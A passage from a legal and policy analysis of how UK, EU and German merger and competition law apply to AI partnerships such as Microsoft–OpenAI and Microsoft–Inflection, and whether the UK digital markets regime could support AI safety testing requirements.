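Toner and McCauley later explained why they had voted to dismiss Altman in an *Economist* article, headlined with their claim that AI firms must not govern themselves. The CMA cited the article only as evidence that the dismissal was unconnected with Microsoft. It did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss him.

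### Money, computing power and licences

The CMA also examined how the partnership had worked over several years. It grouped the evidence into investment and governance, computing supply, and intellectual property.

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI for a company that had invested over $13 billion in it. Its voting rights gave it the usual protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right. It gained the right to appoint a non-voting observer in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. By January 2025 the board had grown from four members to ten, nearly all of them independent.

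Microsoft had more say informally. The CMA found that senior managers at the two companies were in regular contact, and that Microsoft had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. But OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft's money. It had raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and had obtained a credit facility from a group of banks.

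Supplying computing power gave Microsoft more influence over OpenAI. For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier, while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA concluded that control of this supply allowed Microsoft to put significant pressure on OpenAI. This control had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The companies loosened the exclusivity in January 2025, while the inquiry was still under way, and the CMA counted this against a finding of control. But it thought Microsoft could still use the supply of computing power to exert a high degree of influence.

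The evidence on intellectual property was mixed. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions, notably for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could still use the technology itself, subject to several restrictions. In the first half of 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a possible collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. Around the same time Apple approached OpenAI about building ChatGPT into its devices. That deal went ahead, but Microsoft seems to have been content with it, so it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's independence than it first appears. The launch of ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 is better evidence, because Microsoft itself said that the product directly targeted Microsoft's existing business customers.

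### Why a high degree of influence was not control

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not the power to determine its commercial policy. OpenAI had found new investors, sought computing power elsewhere and made deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests.

A company with material influence may be able to veto some of its partner's plans or make them expensive, while one with de facto control can decide what the plans are. For example, OpenAI might want to launch a product in March while Microsoft wants it to wait until June. If Microsoft can delay the launch by withholding computing capacity, it has influence over that decision. If OpenAI's managers adopt Microsoft's timetable for this and most other products because they have no realistic alternative, Microsoft probably has control.

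The CMA admitted that no "bright line" separates the two levels. It judged the whole relationship as it stood in March 2025, relying particularly on recent changes in computing supply. The published decision omits so much of the evidence on computing and licences that outsiders cannot tell how close the case was. The reasoning is persuasive on the examples that remain, since a company under another's control would be unlikely to compete for its controller's best customers.

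During the inquiry, OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. The CMA recorded this as part of OpenAI's argument that it was independent, and did not consider whether OpenAI spent enough on safety.

The CMA did not need to decide whether the deal met the turnover or share-of-supply threshold, or whether it harmed competition, because Microsoft's level of control had not changed. It said that finding no merger situation did not mean there were no competition concerns. If it had gone further, it would have examined whether Microsoft could deny OpenAI's models to rival cloud and software companies, and how the partnership affected the supply of computing power for AI and competition between the two companies' own models and chatbots. It could still pursue some of these concerns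 under the rules on restrictive agreements or abuse of dominance, but it could not use merger remedies.

The CMA's public case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), dates the launch of the formal merger inquiry to 4 March 2025 and the decision to the following day. Nearly all the work took place in the fifteen months before the statutory timetable began.

### How a hired team became an enterprise

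The CMA found that it could review Microsoft's far smaller deal with Inflection. Inflection, founded in 2022, had built its own foundation models and a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It did not buy Inflection, which kept Pi and continued under a new chief executive.

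Microsoft argued that it had simply recruited people. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), it said that the employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues accepted. It said that the licence was there to protect them from being sued for using what they knew, and that Inflection still owned its products and could sell them to anyone. It also said that the new recruits were working on its own chatbot, Copilot, and that it had no interest in acquiring a second one.

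The Enterprise Act defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". In 2015 the Supreme Court considered this definition in a case about the Eurotunnel group's purchase of ships from SeaFrance, a cross-Channel ferry company that had stopped trading. Many former SeaFrance employees had gone back to work on the ships. The Court distinguished buying a business, whose assets already work in combination, from buying "bare assets" such as equipment and labour that anyone could find separately on the market. The CMA therefore looks for economic continuity, meaning the buyer can carry on at least part of what the old business was doing.

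The CMA found such continuity at Microsoft. AI models and chatbots soon become obsolete without continued development, so the team that does it is the core of the business. Microsoft had acquired a group with established projects, priorities and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of engineers from different companies. The team could continue developing consumer AI, even if the product now had another name. The CMA thought the staff and their know-how would have been enough to make an enterprise even without the licence, which strengthened the conclusion.

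Microsoft made separate job offers to Inflection's staff, but this did not change the CMA's view that it could review the deal. Inflection had agreed to waive its legal claims before Microsoft made the offers, and the offers depended on that agreement. The core of the team had moved to Microsoft, regardless of how the individual contracts were written.

This is a sensible way to treat a deal that gave Microsoft most of what a takeover would have. It does create some uncertainty for ordinary recruitment, because the CMA cannot say in advance exactly when hiring staff becomes acquiring an enterprise. Hiring six engineers from six teams plainly does not qualify, but hiring an entire product group may. No court has reviewed the point in this case, since Microsoft won clearance and had little reason to appeal.

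The CMA next had to find a threshold that the deal met. Inflection's UK revenue was too low for the turnover test, and Pi was free to use, so the CMA instead counted visits from the UK to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of these visits, with Inflection contributing no more than 5 percentage points. The CMA thought the data were good enough for a jurisdictional test, although they left out visits through apps and some smaller chatbots.

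Most of that share must have belonged to OpenAI. The CMA included ChatGPT in Microsoft's total because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. So Microsoft's 2019 investment, which the CMA could no longer review, helped bring a different deal within its powers five years later.

The four-month limit would normally have expired in July 2024. It moved to 20 September, partly by agreement and partly because the companies had failed to comply with some of the CMA's formal requests for information. The CMA announced its decision on 4 September.

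### Why Inflection's disappearance did little harm

The CMA considered whether Microsoft had removed a significant competitor in consumer chatbots or in foundation models. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was roughly as capable as many of its rivals, but it had a very small share of UK visits and had not built up or kept a large number of users. Rival developers did not regard Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious threat. They could have copied most of the features Inflection was developing if customers had wanted them.

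Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage. None of the potential customers who had looked at its offering could name a feature that made it more attractive than the offerings of more established suppliers. The CMA found no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in either market and cleared the deal.

That finding removed the legal basis for any remedy. A developer with hardly any customers can still matter a good deal for safety, but any tests for dangerous capabilities that ended when Inflection's staff left would have been in the same position as Alder's pathogen tests, because they had not made Inflection a strong competitor.

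### Mistral and Anthropic

The other three inquiries ended before the CMA assessed competition. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer, which included a €15 million investment, computing power and the sale of Mistral's models through Microsoft's cloud. The CMA decided in May that Microsoft had not acquired material influence. It later recalled in the OpenAI decision that it had identified three possible sources of influence in AI deals during the Mistral inquiry: commitments to use a company's computing power, distribution agreements and the prospect of future collaboration. For each, the CMA examines whether the arrangement makes the developer dependent enough for its partner to influence or control the developer's commercial policy.

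Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic and supplied it with cloud computing. Amazon's $4 billion investment did not meet the thresholds for UK merger control. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, the limit at the time, and the two companies did not meet the 25% share-of-supply test. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It found that Google had not acquired material influence. A developer with two large cloud partners is probably less dependent on either than OpenAI was on Microsoft.

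| Deal | Decision | Where the review ended | Did the CMA assess harm to competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | No |
| Microsoft/Inflection | September 2024 | No realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition | Yes |
| Amazon/Anthropic | September 2024 | Turnover and share of supply too low | No |
| Google/Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | No |
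| Microsoft/OpenAI | March 2025 | No move from material influence to de facto control | No |

Some of these results might differ for a new deal. A developer whose UK sales have grown past £100 million now meets the turnover test regardless of who invests in it. The hybrid test could also catch a deal like Amazon's while the developer is still small. The CMA has described Amazon and Microsoft as among the largest suppliers of cloud services in the UK, so either might have the necessary 33% share of some cloud service. Amazon would still have to gain a new level of control, and the time limits would prevent the CMA from revisiting the original investment.

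The thresholds are therefore less of an obstacle than they were in 2024. Control is the harder condition to meet, and it depends a good deal on the terms companies negotiate. An investor that takes non-voting shares, declines a board seat and lets the developer use other cloud providers gives up some power but makes a merger review less likely.

### The government's closed lists

In January 2026 the UK government proposed to reduce the CMA's discretion over jurisdiction. Its consultation paper, *Refining Our Competition Regime*, called the existing tests "too open" and proposed to specify in legislation which factors the CMA should consider. For share of supply, these would be the six measures the Act already names, without the catch-all that follows them.

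VinciWorks' *UK Government outlines proposed changes to competition and markets regime*, a summary for compliance staff, lists shareholding thresholds, board seats, veto rights, access to confidential information and commercial arrangements as factors for material influence. According to JD Supra's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda*, the same approach would apply to de facto control, and the government could revisit the list later.

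Dependence on a partner for computing power would probably still count under this proposal, because an exclusive contract to supply it is a commercial arrangement. A licence to use a developer's models is also a commercial arrangement. Most of the CMA's evidence on OpenAI concerned such contracts and how Microsoft used them.

The position is less certain when the developer's dependence on its investor does not come from a contractual right. A developer might be free to buy from any cloud provider but find that only its investor has enough chips. The investor could then exert pressure without an exclusivity clause. The outcome could depend on whether the legislation required the CMA to look at the terms of commercial arrangements, in which case the shortage might be irrelevant, or at their practical effect, in which case it could be decisive.

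Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff is even harder to classify. Microsoft made the offer to the employees, not as part of a bargain with OpenAI, and it was not a shareholding, a board seat, a veto or access to confidential information. Under a strict closed list, the CMA might have had to disregard the events that led it to open the inquiry.

The share-of-supply list could cause a similar difficulty with free products. Pi earned little or nothing from its users, so measuring its share by value would have been almost useless. The CMA would have had to argue that website visits measure quantity, which seems plausible but would invite a challenge. The proposals dealt with measures of share and levels of control, so they would not by themselves have stopped the CMA from treating a hired team as an enterprise.

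The CMA supported the package as a set of specific refinements and said more sweeping changes were unnecessary. *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, argued that the CMA had stretched its tests to reach deals with little connection to the UK, and that the closed lists did not go far enough.

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, included a Competition Reform Bill. Mondaq's *King’s Speech* (2026) reported that the Bill was partly meant to clarify which mergers the CMA was likely to review. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July. On 10 November, Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) reported that the Bill appeared to have been shelved, citing unnamed government sources and a shift in political priorities. It added that the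 business department was still reviewing responses to the consultation, so ministers could return to the idea. The open-ended tests remain law for now.

Travers Smith expects the CMA to be more cautious about unusual measures of share, even without new legislation, because it has promised businesses greater predictability. If so, a deal like Inflection's might escape review today even though the statute still covers it.

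### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, which is above the level at which the CMA generally assumes material influence. But Microsoft already had material influence, so only a move to de facto control or a controlling interest would have created a new merger situation.

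A minority shareholder can sometimes control a company when enough other shareholders do not vote. With 27% of the votes, Microsoft could win an ordinary resolution on its own only if turnout fell below 54%. Even then it could not choose the board, because OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over new computing capacity. The two companies remained closely tied, because OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But the argument that Microsoft determines OpenAI's policy looks weaker than it did when the CMA rejected it.

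If the restructuring did create a merger situation, the four months for reviewing it ended in February 2026. As of June 2026, the CMA had added nothing to its case page since publishing the full decision in April 2025. The authority may still have looked at the new arrangements. Its staff considered Microsoft's briefing note in 2023 without opening a public case, and Mondaq's *The Likely Implications For UK Competition Policy Of Andy Burnham’s Premiership* reports that the CMA now approves more mergers informally in this way. Such a process would be unlikely to produce a safety commitment, because the CMA cannot accept binding undertakings by deciding not to investigate.

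The CMA has also considered AI in reviewing more conventional mergers. In May 2026 it conditionally cleared the merger of Getty Images and Shutterstock. According to Mondaq's *Q3 2026* (2026), the phase 2 panel departed from the CMA's earlier view of the competition the companies faced from generative AI, and recognised that this competition would grow substantially over the next few years. The panel still required remedies in the UK market for editorial images. The AI developers were only competitors of the merging companies, so the CMA had no power to impose conditions on how they built or tested their models.

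## Whether EU competition law reaches the partnerships

In January 2024 the European Commission announced that it was looking into whether it could review the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership as a merger, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU looking at Microsoft’s OpenAI investment* (2024) reported. By the end of June it had concluded that it could not, much sooner than the CMA reached its own decision. EU merger law has no equivalent of material influence, so even the "high degree" of influence that the CMA later described would not have brought the partnership within the Commission's merger powers.

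### Decisive influence and turnover

The EU Merger Regulation covers "concentrations", which are lasting changes in the control of a business. Under Article 3, one company controls another if its shares, contracts or other means let it exercise decisive influence over that company. The power to set the other company's strategy is enough, as is a veto over strategic decisions such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Vetoes that only protect an investor's money, such as a veto over winding up the company, do not count.

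The EU test is a little wider than de facto control in the UK because it covers an investor that can veto a company's strategy, which the CMA might treat as only material influence. But the EU test doesn't cover an investor that can put heavy pressure on a company without being able to decide or block its strategy, which is roughly how the CMA described Microsoft.

Dependence on a supplier can amount to control. The Commission's 2008 notice on jurisdiction cites very important long-term supply contracts or loans combined with structural links, such as a shareholding. A developer that rents nearly all its computing power from its largest shareholder might fit this description. The Commission would still have to show that the dependence gave the shareholder decisive influence. OpenAI's decision to compete for Microsoft's business customers would have been evidence against such influence.

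The companies must also be large enough to meet one of two turnover tests:

| | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover | Over €5 billion | Over €2.5 billion |
| EU turnover of each of at least two companies | Over €250 million | Over €100 million |
| Turnover in individual member states | No requirement | In at least three states, over €100 million combined and over €25 million for each of at least two companies |

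Neither test covers companies that all earn more than two-thirds of their EU turnover in the same member state.

Suppose a large cloud company pays €10 billion for a developer with EU sales of €80 million. The deal meets neither test because the developer's EU sales are too low. The price is irrelevant, and the Regulation has no share-of-supply test that could cover the deal instead. If the developer's EU sales were €300 million, the companies would have to notify the Commission and wait for its approval before completing the deal. This compulsory wait gives the Commission more leverage than the CMA has under the UK's voluntary system, but over a narrower set of deals.

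### Exclusivity between Microsoft and OpenAI

In April 2024, *Microsoft’s $13 billion deal with OpenAI falls short of a takeover* (Stolton, 2024) reported that the Commission would not open a formal merger investigation because it had decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's direction. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, confirmed this on 28 June. She said the key question was "whether Microsoft had acquired control on a long-lasting basis" (Malay Mail, 2024). Without a formal case, the Commission had no reasoned decision to publish, so outsiders know less about its evidence than about the CMA's.

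Vestager added that the Commission's inquiries were continuing. In March it had used its antitrust powers to ask Microsoft, Google, Facebook, TikTok and others for information about AI. According to the Dayton Daily News, it was now following up on the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI to see whether certain exclusivity clauses could harm competitors. Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024) reported that it was also questioning Microsoft's rivals. The Commission was also asking market participants about Google's arrangement to pre-install a small model on Samsung devices.

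Competition law can address an exclusivity clause even if neither company controls the other. If only Microsoft's cloud may offer OpenAI's models, a business that wants to use them through a cloud service has to buy from Microsoft, and a rival cloud company cannot attract that customer by charging less.

The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal abuse case on these questions. An overview on Mondaq describes the Commission's investigation of Meta, which began in December 2025, as its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI. By then Microsoft and OpenAI had loosened their exclusivity over computing power, which removed part of the reason to act.

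New guidelines on Article 102, the EU rule on abuse of dominance, would make such a case easier to argue today in one respect. The Commission adopted them in September 2026, and according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's Article 102 Guidelines*, they presume that exclusive dealing by a dominant company distorts competition unless the company rebuts this with evidence. But they also say that dominance is generally unlikely below a market share of 40%, so the Commission would first have to identify a market that Microsoft dominated. Article 101, which covers agreements, does not require dominance, but the Commission would have to show that the clauses restricted competition, and the companies could claim an exemption.

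In either case, the obvious remedy would be to let OpenAI offer its models through other clouds. More customers could then use the models, but OpenAI would not have to do any more testing.

### How *Illumina/Grail* ended the Inflection referrals

Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to review a merger that falls below the EU thresholds. The merger must affect trade between member states and threaten competition in the state that makes the request. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging national authorities to refer some deals they had no power to review themselves. It wanted to catch purchases of promising companies with few sales.

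The Commission tried this when Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, was buying Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. In April 2021 the Commission accepted a French request to review the deal. Illumina completed the purchase before the review ended, and the Commission later prohibited it. On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court annulled the decisions to accept the referrals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Commission may neither encourage nor accept a referral from a national authority that could not examine the deal under its own law. The Court reasoned that companies need to be able to predict who will review their deals, and that the legislature can change the thresholds if they miss important deals.

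Seven member states had asked the Commission to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but all seven withdrew their requests after the judgment. The Commission acknowledged this on 18 September, a day before its deadline for deciding on the requests. In a statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished, it said that the deal was a concentration but fell below the turnover thresholds. It therefore agreed with the CMA that hiring a team can amount to taking over a business, but it had no power to review this case. Less than three months earlier, in June, Vestager had promised that mass hires that amounted to concentrations would not "slip through our merger control rules".

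The Dutch competition authority, ACM, had supported a referral because it feared that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, which might leave consumers and businesses with fewer chatbots to choose from and less innovation. The CMA had just examined similar concerns and found little harm, so an EU review might well have ended without a remedy.

Some member states can still make referrals like these. Italy's authority can call in certain deals below its national thresholds, and in 2024 it referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps companies divide work among AI chips. The Commission accepted the referral and cleared the deal without conditions that December. Nvidia challenged the referral in the EU's General Court. ACM said in September 2024 that it did not yet have a call-in power.

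A member state with such a power might be able to refer the next deal like Microsoft's with Inflection, but it could not refer another partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI, because Article 22 covers only concentrations.

National authorities can also investigate a completed takeover as an abuse of dominance if no authority has reviewed it as a merger. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Towercast* (2023), a French case about television transmission. The authority would have to show that the buyer was already dominant and that the takeover substantially impeded competition. That is hard to prove in a market as new as AI, but an authority could bring a case against a company that already dominates search or office software.

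### Germany's lower bar and its local activity test

German merger law is closer to the UK's than EU law is. It covers deals that give one company material competitive influence over another, which LexBlog notes is a lower standard than control under EU law. In November 2023 the Bundeskartellamt found that Microsoft had gained this kind of influence over OpenAI.

The deal still fell outside the German competition authority's powers. The authority can review purchases of companies with low sales if the price exceeds €400 million and the target has substantial operations in Germany. It found that OpenAI's activities there were not substantial before 2023. As in the UK, Microsoft had gained its influence before OpenAI had enough local business for the authority to review the deal.

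The Inflection deal fell outside German merger control for much the same reason. The Bundeskartellamt said in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that hiring almost all of Inflection's staff, together with the accompanying agreements, was a merger. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) adds that the staff and agreements represented Inflection's entire competitive potential, and that the deal was worth more than €400 million. But Inflection had only minor operations in Germany.

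This test makes sense for competition, because a national authority has little reason to review a deal that barely affects its own market, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. A developer can train a model capable of helping with a cyberattack before it has any German customers, and its early investors may gain their influence during that period.

Germany also has special rules for very large digital companies. In September 2024 the Bundeskartellamt found that Microsoft was of paramount significance for competition across markets. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) cited Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI as an example of how its position in cloud computing helps it form partnerships with innovative suppliers. The authority can now prohibit Microsoft from certain practices, such as favouring its own products, without proving dominance in each market. These rules cover how Microsoft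 treats competitors and customers. They do not require it to test AI models.

### WhatsApp and publishers' content

The Commission's most forceful action on AI concerns Meta's blocking of rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants, other than its own, from the interface through which businesses connect to WhatsApp. Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor, recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that WhatsApp users had previously been able to chat with assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia.

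Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering interim measures in December 2025. The Commission opened its own investigation that month. In March 2026 Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent in practice to the ban.

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that had applied before the ban, and to keep those terms until the investigation ends. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission had to find both an apparent breach of the competition rules and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current regulation, against the chip company Broadcom. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of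 its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

Meta announced it would appeal, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation* (2026) noted that the Commission had not reached a final decision by early November.

The Commission did not ask for any safety measures, though restoring Meta's old terms would also restore any rules against misuse they contained. The case does show how quickly the Commission can act, since it issued a binding order less than eight months after Meta announced the ban. An authority that feared a dangerous release would want the same speed, but it could not use this power to prevent one because the power covers only irreparable harm to competition.

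In December 2025 the Commission also opened an investigation into how Google uses other people's content for AI. It suspects that Google uses publishers' articles to generate AI answers in its search engine without paying the publishers properly, and that they cannot refuse without risking their place in the search results. It is also examining whether Google trains its models on YouTube videos while barring rival developers from doing the same.

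Opening this investigation did not require Google to change anything. The Commission was concerned about payment, publishers' freedom to refuse and rivals' access to data. A remedy might change the data Google uses to train its models, but it would not require Google to assess whether those models are dangerous.

### The draft merger guidelines

On 30 April 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on how it assesses mergers, to replace those of 2004 and 2008. It planned to finish its review in the last quarter of the year (European Commission, 2026), and The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China* later reported that adoption was days away. The guidelines cannot bring a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI within the Commission's merger powers, because they do not change the definition of a concentration or the turnover thresholds, which the Merger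 Regulation sets.

They matter more once the Commission has a deal to review. Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU* says the draft would extend scrutiny to labour markets, non-controlling minority shareholdings, AI and digital ecosystems. If Microsoft bought another developer, for example, the Commission might consider how Microsoft's stake in OpenAI affected its incentive to compete. The CMA did something similar when it counted ChatGPT in Microsoft's share of chatbot visits.

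The courts have given the Commission broad grounds to object to a deal it can review. In September 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop the travel company Booking from buying eTraveli, which sells flights online. National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026) reports that a merger that entrenches a dominant company's position can be unlawful even if it adds less than 1% to that company's market share. A dominant technology company that bought a very small AI developer could face the same objection.

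The draft also includes an "innovation shield", which would make it easier to get approval for purchases of start-ups and small innovative companies. This could help an established company that buys a young AI developer, unless the Commission finds that the purchase threatens competition.

The European Commission's draft merger guidelines define market power to cover harms other than higher prices. Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026) quotes the definition, which includes the ability to reduce quality, choice, capacity, output, investment, innovation, privacy, sustainability or resilience. Safety is not on the list, though the Commission could treat it as part of quality where customers value it. In its marked-up copy of the Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), the European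 Round Table for Industry (ERT), a lobby group for large companies, proposed wording that mentioned the reliability and security of products. ERT's main aim was to have the Commission give more weight to the benefits that merging companies claim.

Resilience may be the most useful item on the list for a safety argument. If a merger left most European hospitals dependent on one developer's model, a single fault could disrupt all of them, and the Commission might count this as harm from lost competition. But the natural remedy would be to preserve a second supplier. Alder's pathogen tests would still fall outside the analysis, because they have nothing to do with how many suppliers hospitals can choose from.

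The draft gives companies more room to argue that a merger has wider benefits, so they might themselves claim that a combined research team would build safer models. They would still have to show that the benefits reach the customers the merger would otherwise harm.

National governments have a more direct route, because Article 21(4) allows them to impose their own conditions even if the Commission has no competition concern. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines*, the draft includes new guidance on when member states may intervene in this way. A government could try to justify a condition about a powerful model's safety on public security grounds, but the condition would have to be proportionate and comply with the rest of EU law.

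### The Digital Markets Act and its first review

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to gatekeepers' conduct in the services for which the Commission has designated them. The Act's list of services includes operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not foundation models as such. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which would extend the Act to two suppliers of computing power.

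In July 2026 the Commission issued binding measures to let rival AI assistants compete on equal terms on Google's Android system, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Under the Digital Markets Act, security is mainly a reason to limit such access. The Act lets a gatekeeper take necessary and proportionate measures to stop other companies' software from compromising its operating system. The gatekeeper must also follow product safety and cybersecurity law when it complies with the Act. Neither rule lets the Commission create new safety tests for AI models.

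The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned concentrations in the digital sector, however small the target. Member states can use this information to decide whether to refer a deal to the Commission, but since *Illumina/Grail* it has been less useful to those that cannot review the deal themselves. The Commission can also ban a gatekeeper from making certain acquisitions for a limited time if it has systematically broken the Act's rules. Both provisions use the Merger Regulation's definition of a concentration, so neither covers a partnership that leaves the developer independent.

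The Commission published its first statutory review of the Act in the first half of 2026, but the review did not change any of these rules. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to make it cover AI partnerships or to give it a safety purpose.

### A new partnership under today's rules

Suppose a large cloud company, Cedar, pays €3 billion for 20% of Alder, the imaginary developer. Cedar gets no board seat or veto, but becomes Alder's only supplier of computing power for ten years. Alder has EU sales of €300 million, including €90 million in Germany.

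The companies are large enough for EU merger control, but the Commission could review the deal only if Alder's dependence gave Cedar decisive influence, which would be hard to show without a veto. The Bundeskartellamt would be more likely to have jurisdiction, because Alder's German sales are well above the ordinary threshold of €17.5 million, and the stake and the supply contract together could give Cedar material competitive influence.

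The Bundeskartellamt could prohibit the deal or attach conditions to protect competition, but German law does not allow merger conditions that place a company's conduct under continuous supervision. A condition requiring ongoing safety tests would probably break that rule even if it addressed a competition problem. The Commission could separately challenge the ten-year exclusivity, which would probably allow Alder to buy computing power elsewhere.

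EU competition law is harder to apply to Microsoft's existing position in OpenAI than to Cedar's new one, because Microsoft gained its influence years ago. EU merger control would apply if Microsoft now obtained stronger rights, such as a veto over OpenAI's budget. OpenAI has grown so much that the deal would almost certainly meet the turnover thresholds, and Microsoft would need the Commission's approval before it could use the veto. Microsoft can avoid that review by leaving its rights as they are.

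## Whether strategic market status could support a safety requirement

Under the UK's digital markets regime, the CMA can set rules for how a company carries on a digital activity if the company has enough power over that activity, even if it has broken no law and is not involved in a merger. The CMA can also revise the rules as the technology develops, whereas a merger review gives it one chance to act. This would suit AI safety well, since developers keep changing their models. But Parliament specified what the rules may be for and what they may contain, and it did not mention safety in either case.

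### How the CMA designates a company

The CMA starts by identifying a digital activity. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024) defines this as an internet service, digital content, or anything else a company does for the purposes of either, whether or not users pay for it. A chatbot plainly qualifies. Training and testing the model behind it probably qualify too, as work done for the purposes of the service, so a rule about testing would not fail simply because users never see the tests.

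The activity must have a link to the UK, such as a significant number of UK users, and the company must have substantial and entrenched market power in it. To decide whether the power is entrenched, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead and consider how things would develop without a designation. The company must also have a position of strategic significance, which it has if it is very large in the activity, if many other businesses rely on it, if it could extend its power into a range of other activities, or if it can substantially influence how other businesses behave. The company or its group must also have worldwide turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion.

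An investigation normally lasts up to nine months, and the CMA must consult the public before it decides. If the CMA misses the deadline, the company is not designated. A designation lasts five years and allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct in a later, separate decision, by one of two routes.

A pro-competition intervention can go as far as breaking up a business, but the CMA must first find that something is harming competition. Alder's pathogen tests would fall outside this power for the same reason that they fall outside merger remedies. The threshold for a conduct requirement is lower. *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026), the CMA's invitation to comment, explains that the authority can impose one to prevent future harm, without evidence of past or present harm. An authority worried about a dangerous model would need to be able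 to act before harm occurs.

A company that breaches a conduct requirement risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In an overview published before the Act passed, the CMA (2024) said that appeals against its decisions would be heard on judicial review standards, and appeals against fines on their merits. As in merger cases, a court would probably defer to the CMA's economic judgement but not to its view of its own powers.

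### Three objectives and a closed list

Section 19 of the Act lets the CMA impose a conduct requirement only if it is proportionate for the purposes of at least one of three objectives. Under the fair dealing objective, the company should treat users fairly and deal with them on reasonable terms. Under open choices, users should be able to choose freely and easily between the company's services and those of others. Under trust and transparency, users should have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it. All three objectives also cover potential users.

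The requirement must then be one of the thirteen types listed in section 20, in *Part 1 Digital Markets*. Five of these make the company do something, and eight stop it from doing something.

| Requirements to act | Requirements to refrain |
|---|---|
| Trade on fair and reasonable terms | Discriminating between users |
| Handle complaints and disputes effectively | Using its position or data to favour its own products |
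| Give clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information about the activity | Using other activities to strengthen its position in the designated one |
| Explain changes that will materially affect users, with reasonable notice | Making or encouraging users to take its other products as well |
| Present options and default settings so that users can decide in their own interests | Restricting interoperability with other companies' products |
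| | Restricting whether or how people can use the activity |
| | Using data unfairly |
| | Restricting people's ability to use other companies' products |

None of the thirteen permitted types of conduct requirement mentions safety or testing. One, which would stop a firm from restricting how people can use its service, could even work against safety, because a developer that blocks requests for help with hacking is imposing such a restriction. If the CMA ever imposed this requirement on an AI developer, it would have to leave room for safeguards against misuse.

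The Secretary of State can modify the list of permitted types in section 20 by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. That is much quicker than passing a new Act. But this power does not extend to the objectives, which are in section 19. Even if ministers added "testing products before release" as a fourteenth type, the CMA would still have to show that the testing served fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.

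### Google and Apple

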